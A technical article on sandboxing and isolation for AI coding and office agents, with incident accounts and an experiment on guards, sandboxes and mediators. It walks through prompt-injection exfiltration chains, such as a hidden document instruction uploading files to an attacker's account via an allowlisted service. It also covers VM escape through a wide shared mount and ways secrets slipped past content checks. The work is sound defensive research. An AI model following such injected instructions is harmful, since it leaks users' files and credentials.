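File and network limits could have stopped the theft, because they apply regardless of the reason for a request. Claude Code's default sandbox provides only part of this protection, because it leaves the credentials file readable and lets the user approve connections to unfamiliar addresses. Anthropic doesn't say whether the sandbox was on during the exercise. Even with it on, the theft could have succeeded if the user approved the connection. A rule against reading the file would have kept sandboxed commands from getting the credentials, and a strict network allowlist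 would have kept those commands from sending them out.

Users have to set up such protections themselves, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. They can name each file or block all reading outside the project folder. The second option takes less effort but misses secrets inside the project, where developers often keep passwords for the services their software uses.

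Another option is to mask a credential. It works as follows:

1. Claude Code gives the sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder instead of the real password or token.
2. The command includes the placeholder in its request to a service.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the destination is one the user has approved for this credential, and puts the real value in.

Masking prevents an attacker from copying the credential, because a stolen placeholder is useless. But a hijacked command can still use the credential at the approved service, for example to delete data there, because the proxy supplies the real value. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Only narrower permissions at the service can limit what a hijacked command does with the credential.

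### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic. In three of them, code ran before the user had consented to anything.

A project can include Claude Code settings that define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether she trusts it. In the simplest of the three cases, Claude Code read the project's settings before asking. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review a change could therefore run the stranger's hook just by starting Claude Code in the folder.

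This was an ordinary software flaw rather than prompt injection, since nobody had to deceive the model. The sandbox would not have helped, because hooks run outside it with the user's full access. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ignore project settings until the user has accepted the folder, and it advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

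The fix makes the trust prompt more important, but it is also one more prompt that users can click through. A user who trusts a folder may not realise that the project's settings can also loosen parts of the sandbox, for instance by listing commands that should run outside it. Companies can prevent this by making the sandbox compulsory through central settings, in which case Claude Code ignores project settings that would weaken it.

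### Files that other programs run later

A hijacked agent can also do damage through programs outside the sandbox. It is allowed to write in the project folder, and many of these programs use the files there. A code editor may load settings from the project, and Git, the program that records a project's history, can run scripts stored in the project folder. The damage happens later, when a program with the user's full rights acts on what the agent wrote.

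*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, reported ways to bypass the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Nearly all of them relied on a trusted component outside the sandbox later running or accepting something the agent had written.

Claude Code and Codex protect some paths even inside the folder where commands may write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the project's agent settings, shell startup files, the settings folders of common editors, and Git's scripts and configuration. Users cannot exempt any of these paths individually. They can only turn off file isolation entirely, and a project's own settings cannot turn it off. Codex protects a shorter list of paths, making its own settings folders and the entire Git folder read-only.

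Lists like these cannot include everything that someone might run later. The agent's job is to write source code, tests and build scripts, and the developer will run them. OpenAI warns that other tools or people may run such files outside the sandbox. It advises developers to work on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the project's history), save their work often and review every change as they would a colleague's. Safety then depends on human attention again, though reviewing a finished change is probably easier than judging dozens of separate commands while the agent works.

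A similar problem can occur within a single session. A user may exclude a command from the sandbox because it doesn't work there. If that command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends making exclusions as narrow as possible.

The file and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can write anywhere could alter a program that has network access so that it sends data out. If the network is open, the agent could send out any secret it can read.

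### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

The NVIDIA AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. It bases the list on its own experience, not on a measured comparison.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Required:** allow network connections only to known destinations | An injection could otherwise send data out or give the attacker remote control of the computer |
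| **Required:** block writing outside the project folder | Some files there run automatically, and others could redirect data to an attacker |
| **Required:** block all changes to the agent's configuration files | They can contain commands that run outside the sandbox and instructions that shape later sessions |
| **Recommended:** block reading outside the project folder | The agent has less chance to explore the machine and find secrets |
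| **Recommended:** sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Hooks and MCP servers otherwise escape the limits |
| **Recommended:** use a VM or similar | A flaw in the sandbox's kernel then doesn't directly expose the host's |
| **Recommended:** ask every time an action needs an exception | Approval for a harmless action could otherwise cover a later hostile one |
| **Recommended:** supply secrets from outside the sandbox | The agent cannot reveal a password that it never receives |
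| **Recommended:** clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Code and secrets otherwise build up in them |

The default settings of both products fall short of this standard. Neither blocks reading outside the project. When a Claude Code user approves a host, the approval lasts for the rest of the session, or permanently if she chooses, whereas NVIDIA wants a new decision each time. Auto mode comes closer because it opens a host for only one command, but a model makes the decision.

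NVIDIA is particularly strict about configuration files. It says that only the user should be able to change them, by editing them directly, and that the agent's software shouldn't ask the user to approve a change. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing these files, but if a command fails for this reason, the agent may offer to run it again outside the sandbox, which is the kind of approval NVIDIA wants to rule out.

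Asking the user every time could bring back approval fatigue, which NVIDIA itself warns about, so it recommends making such requests rare. A company first blocks access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the block. The agent may then read and write freely in the project folder, except for configuration files, and perform a few named operations outside it. Everything else requires a person's approval. How often the agent has to ask depends on how well the named operations are chosen, and NVIDIA admits that no single list suits everyone.

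Many companies have yet to apply basic controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, lists four failures that the company's red team repeatedly found over the previous six months, including missing egress controls and secrets stored in plain text.

### The six kinds of damage

A sandbox's protection against data disclosure depends on its network settings. By default, Codex prevents commands from sending a stolen key anywhere unless the user approves network access. In Claude Code, the user must turn on the sandbox and then refuse connections to unfamiliar hosts to get this protection. In both products, tools that run outside the sandbox could still send data out.

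Sandboxed commands can do little damage to files outside the project, but they can delete or change any source code inside it, which the developer then depends on Git to restore. Codex keeps Git's folder read-only, so a hijacked command cannot destroy the saved history along with the code. Claude Code protects Git's scripts and configuration but lets commands write to the rest of the folder so that the agent can commit its work. A copy of the history on another machine is therefore more valuable to Claude Code users than to Codex users.

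Accounts are harder to misuse when a command cannot reach the service. This protection does not cover connected tools, which act through their own access to the user's accounts. Codex always asks before it uses a connected tool for an action that the tool labels destructive, but this rule may not apply if the label is missing or wrong.

The protected paths block many of the ways an attack could persist, including through startup files and hooks. Anthropic's list of protected paths in the project folder does not name CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, like an agent's memory. An injection written there could influence the agent again in later sessions. Malicious code in the project can also remain until somebody notices it.

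Such code is also the most likely way for an attack to spread to other systems, because developers share projects. NVIDIA notes that one poisoned configuration file can affect everyone who copies the project. Text can also spread an attack. When Anthropic's staff discussed the February prompt on Slack, someone realised that some internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The team added a marker to the conversation to reveal whether an agent had picked it up.

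Neither sandbox protects against corrupted output. An injection could lead the agent to add a subtle security flaw to files it is allowed to change, or to report that it had fixed a fault when it hadn't. NVIDIA leaves this risk out of its guidance and treats checking the agent's output as the user's responsibility.

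## Claude Cowork, a desktop agent in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as sorting a folder of documents or drafting a report from them. Like Claude Code, it runs shell commands, but most of its users are not programmers and cannot judge whether a command is safe. Approval prompts had already made developers less attentive, and they would have protected these users even less. Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on and did not depend on the user's expertise, so the first version, a research preview released in January 2026, ran in a full virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer.

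### How a virtual machine separates a guest from its host

A program in a process sandbox still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. A VM runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside the VM. A flaw in the guest kernel can give an attacker control of the guest, but the attacker still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

The processor has a mode for guests in which ordinary instructions run directly, at close to full speed. If the guest tries to do something that would affect the real machine, such as reconfiguring its hardware, the processor pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor.

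The processor also keeps the guest out of the host's memory. On an ordinary computer, programs use virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps tables that tell the processor which physical location each address refers to. In a VM, the processor translates each address twice:

1. The guest kernel's tables convert the program's address into a location in the memory that the VM appears to have.
2. The hypervisor's tables convert that location into one in the computer's real memory.

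The guest cannot change the second set of tables. If those tables have no entry for the memory that holds the user's web browser, no address the guest uses can reach that memory. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the guest kernel, because that kernel controls only the first translation.

A guest also needs devices, such as a disk and a network card. The hypervisor usually simulates them, and software on the host carries out the guest's requests. A bug in that software could let an attacker escape the VM, so designers include as few devices as they can. A microVM such as Firecracker leaves out most of the hardware that a full VM simulates, including graphics, sound and USB ports. It keeps little more than a network card, a disk and a text console, so it starts in a fraction of a second and gives hostile code less to attack.

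Cowork's VM has to share folders with the host because the agent works on the user's own documents. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, the agent reaches these files through VirtIO, a standard family of simulated devices. A shared folder is a deliberate opening in the VM's boundary, and memory translation doesn't limit which files pass through it.

### What the first version shared with the guest

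Cowork used the operating system's built-in hypervisor, Apple's on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. According to Anthropic, the VM could access nothing on the host except the workspace folder the user had selected and the `.claude` folder, which holds the agent's settings.

Cowork can share a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. Even in the third mode, a command that can write to a file can usually replace its contents, which may be as bad as deleting it. At least one edition appears not to offer this choice. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, written for organisations that run Claude Desktop on third-party platforms, describes full read and write access to everything in an attached folder. Administrators at these organisations can limit which folders users attach.

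A folder limit must also account for symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside an approved folder could point to a private folder outside it, so Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

The user's credentials stay in the keychain, the host operating system's encrypted store, and never enter the VM. The VM receives a token with limited permissions that is valid for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own login, so a stolen token would give an attacker much less access than a stolen password.

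Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two work outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent became root, the Linux administrator account that controls the whole guest. The other four work inside the guest, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it expected to rely mainly on the outer two. Limits on system calls, for example, depend on the guest kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can remove them.

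At first, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork therefore had no process outside the virtual machine that could let a command run unconfined.

### Moving the agent out of the VM

Under this arrangement, if the VM failed to start, the agent failed too and could not help the user find out what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host, while the code that Claude writes still runs in the VM. It also moved local MCP servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the VM and updates to the VM could break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with databases or other programs there. Anthropic was still moving organisations from the research preview to the new design in June 2026, according to its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

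Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact because the VM still restricts which files and network connections the agent's code can access. This seems right for shell commands. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that when the VM is unavailable, shell commands fail instead of running on the host, while the file and web tools continue to work.

But those file and web tools now run in the desktop app, whose permission system has to enforce the limits. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the edition for US government agencies, says the file tools ask the user before they read or write outside the attached folders. An injection could lead the agent to request a private file, and the user could approve the request by mistake. In the original design, the VM would not have contained the file, so no prompt could have made it available.

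Moving the agent loop to the host also makes ordinary software flaws more serious. When the loop ran inside Cowork's guest, a flaw like the one that let Claude Code run an untrusted project's hooks would have given an attacker access only to the guest. With the loop on the host, such a flaw could give the attacker the user's own access to the computer.

Moving the local MCP servers probably weakened security more than moving the loop did, and Anthropic's claim of minimal impact does not cover that change. Anthropic says Cowork now treats these servers as Claude Desktop does, like any other software a user chooses to install. The security company LayerX demonstrates the risk in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. It found that instructions in a calendar entry could make Claude run code through an extension with full access to the computer.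 The user only had to ask Claude to take care of recent events.

Anthropic declined to act on the report, saying that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Treating the servers like installed software helps against a malicious server, because people can inspect its code before they install it, but not against an injection that misuses a legitimate server. Anthropic itself warns that auditing a tool's code does not address prompt injection. Administrators can remove the risk by switching off local servers and desktop extensions, but users then lose those tools.

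### A theft through Anthropic's own service

In mid-January 2026, two days after the preview's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal a user's files without escaping from the VM. Anthropic later described the same kind of theft as a third-party disclosure. It did not name the researchers, but the details match PromptArmor's. The demonstration went as follows:

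1. The user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploads another document that contains a hidden injection.
2. The user asks Claude to analyse the folder. Claude reads the uploaded document, and the injection causes it to produce a tool call that sends the largest available file to Anthropic's file-storage service.
3. The request includes an API key, a secret string that tells the service which account is making the request. This key came with the injection and belongs to the attacker.
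4. The egress proxy compares the destination with its allowlist. Cowork cannot function without Anthropic's service, so the service is on the list and the proxy lets the request through.
5. Anthropic's servers store the file in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude about its contents.

Cowork never asked for the user's approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The attack copied data without altering the originals.

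The VM worked as designed. The hijacked code stayed in the guest, read only files the user had shared, and contacted only a service on the allowlist. Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain made no difference, because the attacker supplied a different credential.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, a malicious integration guide led the more resistant Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route. These tests show that the route was open, but PromptArmor gives no success rates.

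According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork came out, and Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* dates his report to October and says it concerned Claude Code, not claude.ai. Both accounts say the flaw had not been fixed when Cowork came out.

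Anthropic had warned users of the preview to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that this was unfair to non-programmers. The warning was also in tension with Anthropic's reason for using a VM, which was that non-programmers should not have to judge what the agent does.

### How Anthropic closed the route

Anthropic's fix, which it described in May 2026, ties requests to the VM that sends them. A proxy inside the VM intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's service and passes on only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which might have opened another way out of the VM.

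Checking the key on Anthropic's servers would not have worked. The attacker's key is valid and customers may store files in their own accounts, so an upload from a hijacked Cowork session looks like any other customer's upload. The VM is the only place to detect that the request came from a Cowork session that should be using a different credential.

Because of the proxy's position, an attacker with full control of the guest might be able to get around it. The fix therefore works best against hijacked code that runs with limited permissions, as the code in PromptArmor's demonstration did.

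### An allowlist entry as a grant of capability

Before the disclosure, Anthropic's engineers thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Afterward, they came to see each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's service to run the model, but the same entry also let code upload files to any Anthropic account.

The same problem affects other services, including Amazon's S3, as Gebala pointed out for AgentCore. A package registry is a less obvious example. A developer may allow access to one so that the agent can download libraries, but if the registry also accepts uploads at the same address, hijacked code could use the attacker's account to publish a stolen file there.

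A safer filter would check what each request does and whose account it uses, as well as where it goes. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and interpret each service's requests. Anthropic could do so for its own service because it designed it and issues the tokens. It describes no equivalent check for other companies' services, so an organisation that adds one to the list should consider everything a stranger's account could do there.

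The theft also supported the engineers' earlier decision to review their own software most closely, because their custom allowlist proxy failed and the hypervisor did not.

### A share wider than the user's folder

The custom parts of Cowork's VM caused another security problem in July 2026. Researchers at Accomplish AI reported that a Cowork session could read files across the user's Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The session first used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root, then reached the files through a writable shared mount that covered the whole host.

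Cowork had apparently shared much more of the disk with the guest than the user had selected, and relied on controls inside the guest to keep the rest out of reach. Those controls failed once the session became root. These accounts describe no break in the hypervisor's separation of memory. Sharing that much of the disk conflicts with Anthropic's statement in May that nothing on the host was visible apart from the two shared folders. If the host had shared only the selected folder, becoming root in the guest would have revealed no other host files.

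The researchers tested the attack on their own Mac, and the security company SOCRadar found no confirmed use by criminals. SOCRadar also reports that Anthropic classified the submission as "Informative". It is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed for everyone, because 9to5Mac mentions a patch but also says that people who run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they tighten their settings.

According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), Armadin, another security company, had reported a way around the Windows version's isolation and network limits. Anthropic disputed that this was a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

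### Running Cowork in the cloud

By October 2026, Anthropic had made the cloud the default place to run Cowork, keeping local sessions only for existing desktop installations. The stated reasons are mostly practical. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an Anthropic employee's explanation that users disliked the disk space and battery power the local VM used and the slowdown it caused, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

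The move also changed the isolation:

| Component | First version | After the loop moved | Cloud version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | VM | Desktop app | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Code that Claude writes | VM | VM | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Access to the user's files | Folder shared with the VM | Shared folder, and file tools in the app | Requests to the desktop app |
| Local MCP servers | VM | User's computer | User's computer, through the app |

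In the cloud, the agent loop and the code are again behind the same boundary. Each session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code inside cannot reconfigure the proxy, even as root. The only credentials in the sandbox are session tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers handle calls to connectors and keep the connectors' credentials out of the sandbox.

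The session can still act on the user's computer when the desktop app is open. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local MCP servers, the browser and screen control among the things it can reach. The app checks each request against the user's permissions, so here too protection depends on software outside the sandbox. Files that Claude opens also go to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some organisations may not accept.

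### What security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which checks the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software could not monitor what the agent was doing. The VM prevented it, because EDR on the host can observe the hypervisor's process but cannot inspect the programs in the guest. Running the code in the cloud does not help, because the company has no EDR there.

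Anthropic instead lets administrators export event logs from Cowork and examine them afterwards, which it acknowledges is different from live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use. By October, the Compliance API included Cowork's activity.

The exported logs may contain little information about an attack. In the government edition, they record the tool's name, how long it ran, whether it succeeded and whether someone approved it. A theft like the one PromptArmor demonstrated could appear there as an ordinary, successful shell command. A more detailed record stays on the user's computer, where investigators would have to collect it.

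Companies therefore give up some ability to detect an attack in exchange for a stronger limit on its effects. This trade-off is easier to justify when a session holds a few unimportant files than when it has access to the customer database.

### The six kinds of damage

The VM most clearly protects files outside the workspace. If the shares are as narrow as Anthropic described, hijacked code cannot change or delete those files. It can damage files inside the workspace unless the user shares them read-only, because Cowork writes changes directly to the originals. An accountant who shares a folder of final accounts could lose them to an injection in a single supplier's letter and would need a backup to recover them.

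The data an attacker can extract through prompt injection depends on what the user has shared and what the network rules allow. Anthropic closed the route through its own service, but connectors give an attacker other routes. In the government edition, connectors don't follow the sandbox's allowlist, so the agent may still be able to send email even if an administrator blocks code from reaching any outside address.

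The same connectors also let a hijacked agent misuse the user's accounts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that connectors carry the user's full permissions, and that on some plans Claude can control the screen without a sandbox, so it can reach any open application. As with masked credentials in Claude Code, the agent can use the real credentials even though they are kept out of the virtual machine, in this case through a connector. Administrators of the government edition can require approval for each action, and Anthropic doesn't let them remove that requirement for sending email through Microsoft 365.

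An attack can persist in whatever outlasts the session, such as a poisoned document in the user's folder. Anthropic warns that memory, standing instructions and the saved state of scheduled tasks can also bring an injection back each time the agent starts.

The cloud sandbox limits spread to other systems by blocking connections to private network addresses. Documents can still carry an injection to a colleague's agent, especially if the workspace is on a shared drive. On Windows, shell commands in the local VM cannot reach network drives, but Claude's file tools can write to them from outside the VM.

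No version of the VM checks whether the agent's work is correct. If Cowork summarizes fifty property valuations, an injection in one could lead it to report a wrong figure. Cowork's intended users may be well placed to notice the error, since they know property better than shell commands, but only if they compare the summary with the valuations.

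## An experiment that compares a guard, a sandbox and a mediator

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attack stole a file from Cowork by sending it to a destination on the allowlist. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied the same weakness under controlled conditions. They ran one coding agent on the same set of tasks under five combinations of controls. Some tasks contained an injection and the rest were harmless. For each combination, they counted how many injections did harm and how many harmless tasks the agent still completed.

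### The five combinations

The agent could read and write files, run shell commands and send web requests to two services, of which the rules approved only one. The researchers compared:

- No control.
- A guard, which checks each tool call before other software carries it out. This one had fixed rules on file paths, shell commands and destinations.
- A sandbox, in this case a container with no network connection and with certain protected files set to read-only.
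- The guard and the sandbox, with a mediator on the host that sends the web requests the guard approves. Those requests go straight to the mediator and never pass through the sandbox.
- The same arrangement with a content check, which records the lines of the project's secrets file when a run starts and refuses any web request that contains one of them.

The sandboxed combinations also refuse some plainly forbidden calls before they reach the container, so a refusal doesn't always mean the container blocked the call. In a separate test, the agent tried to change protected files by using other names for them, which the early checks didn't recognise. The container blocked every attempt.

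Each run had a fake secrets file containing a new random marker. Two local servers, one of them unapproved, recorded every request they received, and the researchers compared the project's files before and after each run. They counted a run as harmful if the marker reached either server, if the agent contacted the unapproved one, or if a protected file appeared or changed. They didn't rely on the controls' own logs, because a control can log a refusal on one path while the data leaves by another.

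The smaller set had seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, and the larger had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Running each task twice under every combination gave 110 runs for the smaller set and 300 for the larger.

| Controls | Harmful attack runs, smaller set | Harmless runs completed, smaller set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
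| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

### Safety against useful work

The sandbox was the only control with no observed harm in either set, and the only one that stopped harmless work. Every harmless task that needed an upload failed, and no others did. Such tasks made up a quarter of the harmless tasks in the smaller set and half in the larger, so the sandbox lost those same shares of the harmless runs. Neither figure predicts the loss in a real workplace. A team could estimate its own loss better by counting how many of its tasks need the network.

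The mediator restored all 14 failed uploads, but it also delivered the secret in two attack runs of the smaller set and four of the larger, the same numbers as with the guard alone. The sandbox did prevent the two changes to protected files that the guard had missed in the larger set, because those files were now read-only. It couldn't prevent the disclosures because the requests that carried them no longer went through it.

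The sandbox's record of zero harmful runs needs some caution, because half of the attack runs in the smaller set and two-thirds in the larger did no harm even without controls. The researchers calculate that zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and zero out of 36 with up to 8%. These limits are too low, because the calculation treats two runs of the same task as independent. The pattern does seem repeatable on these tasks, since two earlier rounds of the 300-run set gave the same counts of harm, except that the content check let through one disclosure instead of two.

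Singh and Srinivasa also checked whether the agent finished its legitimate task during an attack. In the larger set it did so in 29 of 36 runs without controls and in 23 with all of them. It is hard to tell whether this drop is a further drawback of the controls, because six of the 18 attack tasks counted as complete only if a protected file had changed. In those tasks, a control that protected the file made the agent fail.

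### A status report with a secret added

Suppose a user asks the agent to write a short status report and publish it to the company's status service. The project's instructions contain an injection that presents the secrets file as a routine attachment. The model produces a tool call to the approved service with both the report and the secret in the request body.

| Checkpoint | Information available to it | What its rule tests | Outcome |
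|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | The tool, the destination and the full text of the request | The destination | Approves the request |
| Sandbox | The destination of an attempted connection | Nothing, since it allows no connections | Blocks the request, and would block the honest report too |
| Mediator | The full text of the request | Whether the guard approved it | Delivers the report and the secret |
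| Mediator with content check | The full text of the request | Also whether the text contains a line from the secrets file | Blocks the request if the secret is in its original form |

The guard received the whole request but checked only its destination. Singh and Srinivasa distinguish destination authorization, which is permission to contact a service, from payload authorization, which is permission to send it particular data. An allowlist of addresses grants only destination authorization, although people easily mistake it for both. The mediator then becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access to send data that the user never meant to release.

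In the experiment, the researchers owned both servers and counted any delivery of the secret as harm. In practice, an attacker who gets a secret sent to an approved service also needs a way to read it there, such as their own account on that service, which is how the Cowork theft worked.

The researchers let the agent read the secrets file because coding agents often need configuration files, and because a ban on reading would have prevented the disclosures under every combination and hidden the differences between them. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it leaves out a control that many developers could use. If the file isn't in the sandbox, or holds only placeholders as in Claude Code's masking, no request can carry the real secret, whatever the guard checks.

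Filters that look for hostile text would probably not have helped. The researchers ran the files from 19 attack tasks through PromptGuard 2, a small model that Meta trained to recognise injections. It flagged none of them, though it did flag three blatant jailbreaks included for comparison. The injections may have passed because they read like ordinary project documentation, but the filter also cut off long inputs, so it may not have processed every injection in full.

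### Why the content check missed altered secrets

The content check searches a request for an exact copy of a complete line from the secrets file. In the smaller set, the agent copied whole lines, and the check stopped both disclosures without blocking any harmless upload. In the larger set, the check failed on one task in both runs because the agent had put the secret into the request in a slightly different form. No complete line matched, so the mediator delivered the request.

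In that task, the agent altered the secret while fitting it into the request, although the injection contained no instruction to do so. An attacker who knew about the check could instruct the agent to alter the secret, so two failures in 36 runs probably understates the failure rate against such an attacker.

Adding more patterns would catch more forms, but the same information can take any number of forms. The researchers' own detector had this problem too. In a separate set of 72 runs, they used tasks in which the agent sent the secret in an altered form, and the detector searched for several such forms. It found five disclosures and missed three, which the researchers discovered only when they decoded the requests afterwards. Until then, the guard on its own appeared to have stopped both disclosures it faced in that test, but it had stopped neither.

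Those 72 runs also included a rule that doesn't depend on the form of the secret. Once the agent had opened the secrets file with its reading tool, the rule blocked every later web request and shell command. In effect, it applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a sequence, so an agent loses its means of communication once it acquires private data. None of the six attack runs under this rule caused observed harm. But the agent completed only two of six harmless runs, compared with four without controls, because the rule also blocked it from publishing an honest report after reading the file. The sandbox alone had the same result. Only reads made with that one tool trigger the rule, so it can miss private data the agent gets in other ways.

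### The same test with existing products

Singh and Srinivasa wrote the guard in the main experiment themselves, so its blind spot might have been a result of its simple rules. In an 80-run follow-up, they used two existing products. SafeAgents sits between the model and the agent's software and can remove a tool call before the software receives it. OpenShell restricts the files and network connections available to the agent's processes. They still used their own mediator, so the results don't reveal a flaw in either product.

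| Controls | Harmful runs among scored attack runs | Unscored runs | Harmful runs out of 12 if every unscored run did harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither product's restrictions | 10 of 12 | 0 | 10 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 of 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with the mediator | 2 of 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 of 4 |

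The results showed the same trade-off. With OpenShell alone, no harm was observed, but neither harmless upload succeeded. The mediator restored the uploads but also delivered the complete secrets file in both runs of the task that resembles the status report above. Using SafeAgents with OpenShell showed no advantage over OpenShell alone, which already had no harmful runs and so left little room for improvement.

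The 12 unscored runs come from SafeAgents' second stage. A scanner first applies 131 checks to each tool call. It immediately blocks calls with serious findings and can pass those with milder ones to a judge, a language model that decides whether to allow the call. The judge received 18 calls. It blocked six and gave no answer that SafeAgents could read for the other 12. SafeAgents blocks a call when its judge fails, which is a sensible default, but the researchers left those runs unscored because a block caused by an error isn't evidence that the judge can recognise an attack.

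The errors seem to have come from SafeAgents' limit of 256 tokens on the judge's output. When the researchers replayed the 18 calls with that limit, the same 12 failed, and each used all 256 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge blocked all 18 and never used more than 420. The replay can't recover the original answers, and it doesn't measure how often the judge would block harmless calls. A higher limit also wouldn't have stopped the two mediated disclosures, because neither request reached the judge.

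### Allowing only a fixed message

Another way to authorise a payload is to specify what may be sent instead of searching for forbidden content. Lampson's masking did this, and Singh and Srinivasa tried a strict version on the status report. The mediator would deliver only a fixed public message to one address, in one of four exact spellings.

The experiment ran one attack task and its harmless counterpart twice under each of three arrangements, all with SafeAgents and OpenShell. Without a mediator, nothing got out. With an unrestricted mediator, both secrets and both honest reports got out. With the fixed format, the mediator rejected all four. The honest reports had the right content, but the rule required a real line break and the agent had written it as two visible characters, as the project's instructions displayed it.

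The researchers then loosened the rule on layout but kept the rule on content strict. The mediator now converted each message to a standard form before comparing it with the approved text. In four new runs, it delivered both honest reports and refused both secrets. The strict layout rule, rather than the control of content, had therefore caused the lost work.

The test has only four runs, and the researchers designed the second rule after seeing how the first one failed. In an earlier attempt at the same four runs, one harmless run reached its limit of ten model responses before it tried to publish anything. The larger problem, which also limits Lampson's masking, is that somebody has to know the message in advance. The method suits a service that receives "status OK" every hour, but not an agent that writes new summaries.

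### Limits of the experiment

All of these runs used one small model, a compressed version of Gemma 4 with 8 billion parameters, hosted on the researchers' own computer. Larger commercial models resist injection much better, so the share of attacks that worked without controls is a poor guide to how often attacks would work on them. The finding about the mediator depends less on the model, because a mediator that checks only addresses will deliver any secret that a hijacked agent sends to an approved address, even if hijackings are rare.

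The researchers wrote the tasks and had tried them before the final runs. The injections were fixed text that no attacker adapted to the controls. Some disclosures may have gone undetected. The paper is a preprint, and its data and code are not yet public.

Singh and Srinivasa work at Suprep AI Labs. Their paper has no competing-interests statement, so it doesn't show whether the company has a commercial stake in SafeAgents or OpenShell. The results don't obviously favour either one, since SafeAgents let secrets through and OpenShell lost the uploads.

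### CapScope: separate permissions for each sub-agent

The guard in this experiment applied one set of rules to the whole task. Many coding agents now divide a task, with an orchestrator that delegates parts of it to sub-agents. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, use this division to limit what an injection can do. Their system, CapScope, is a guard that gives each sub-agent its own permissions:

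1. Before the agent reads any of the project's files, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the file names. It proposes which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run.
2. Ordinary software checks the proposal and fixes it as a ceiling. Text that the agent reads later cannot raise the ceiling.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants only those that lie within the ceiling.
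4. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it and refuses anything they don't cover.

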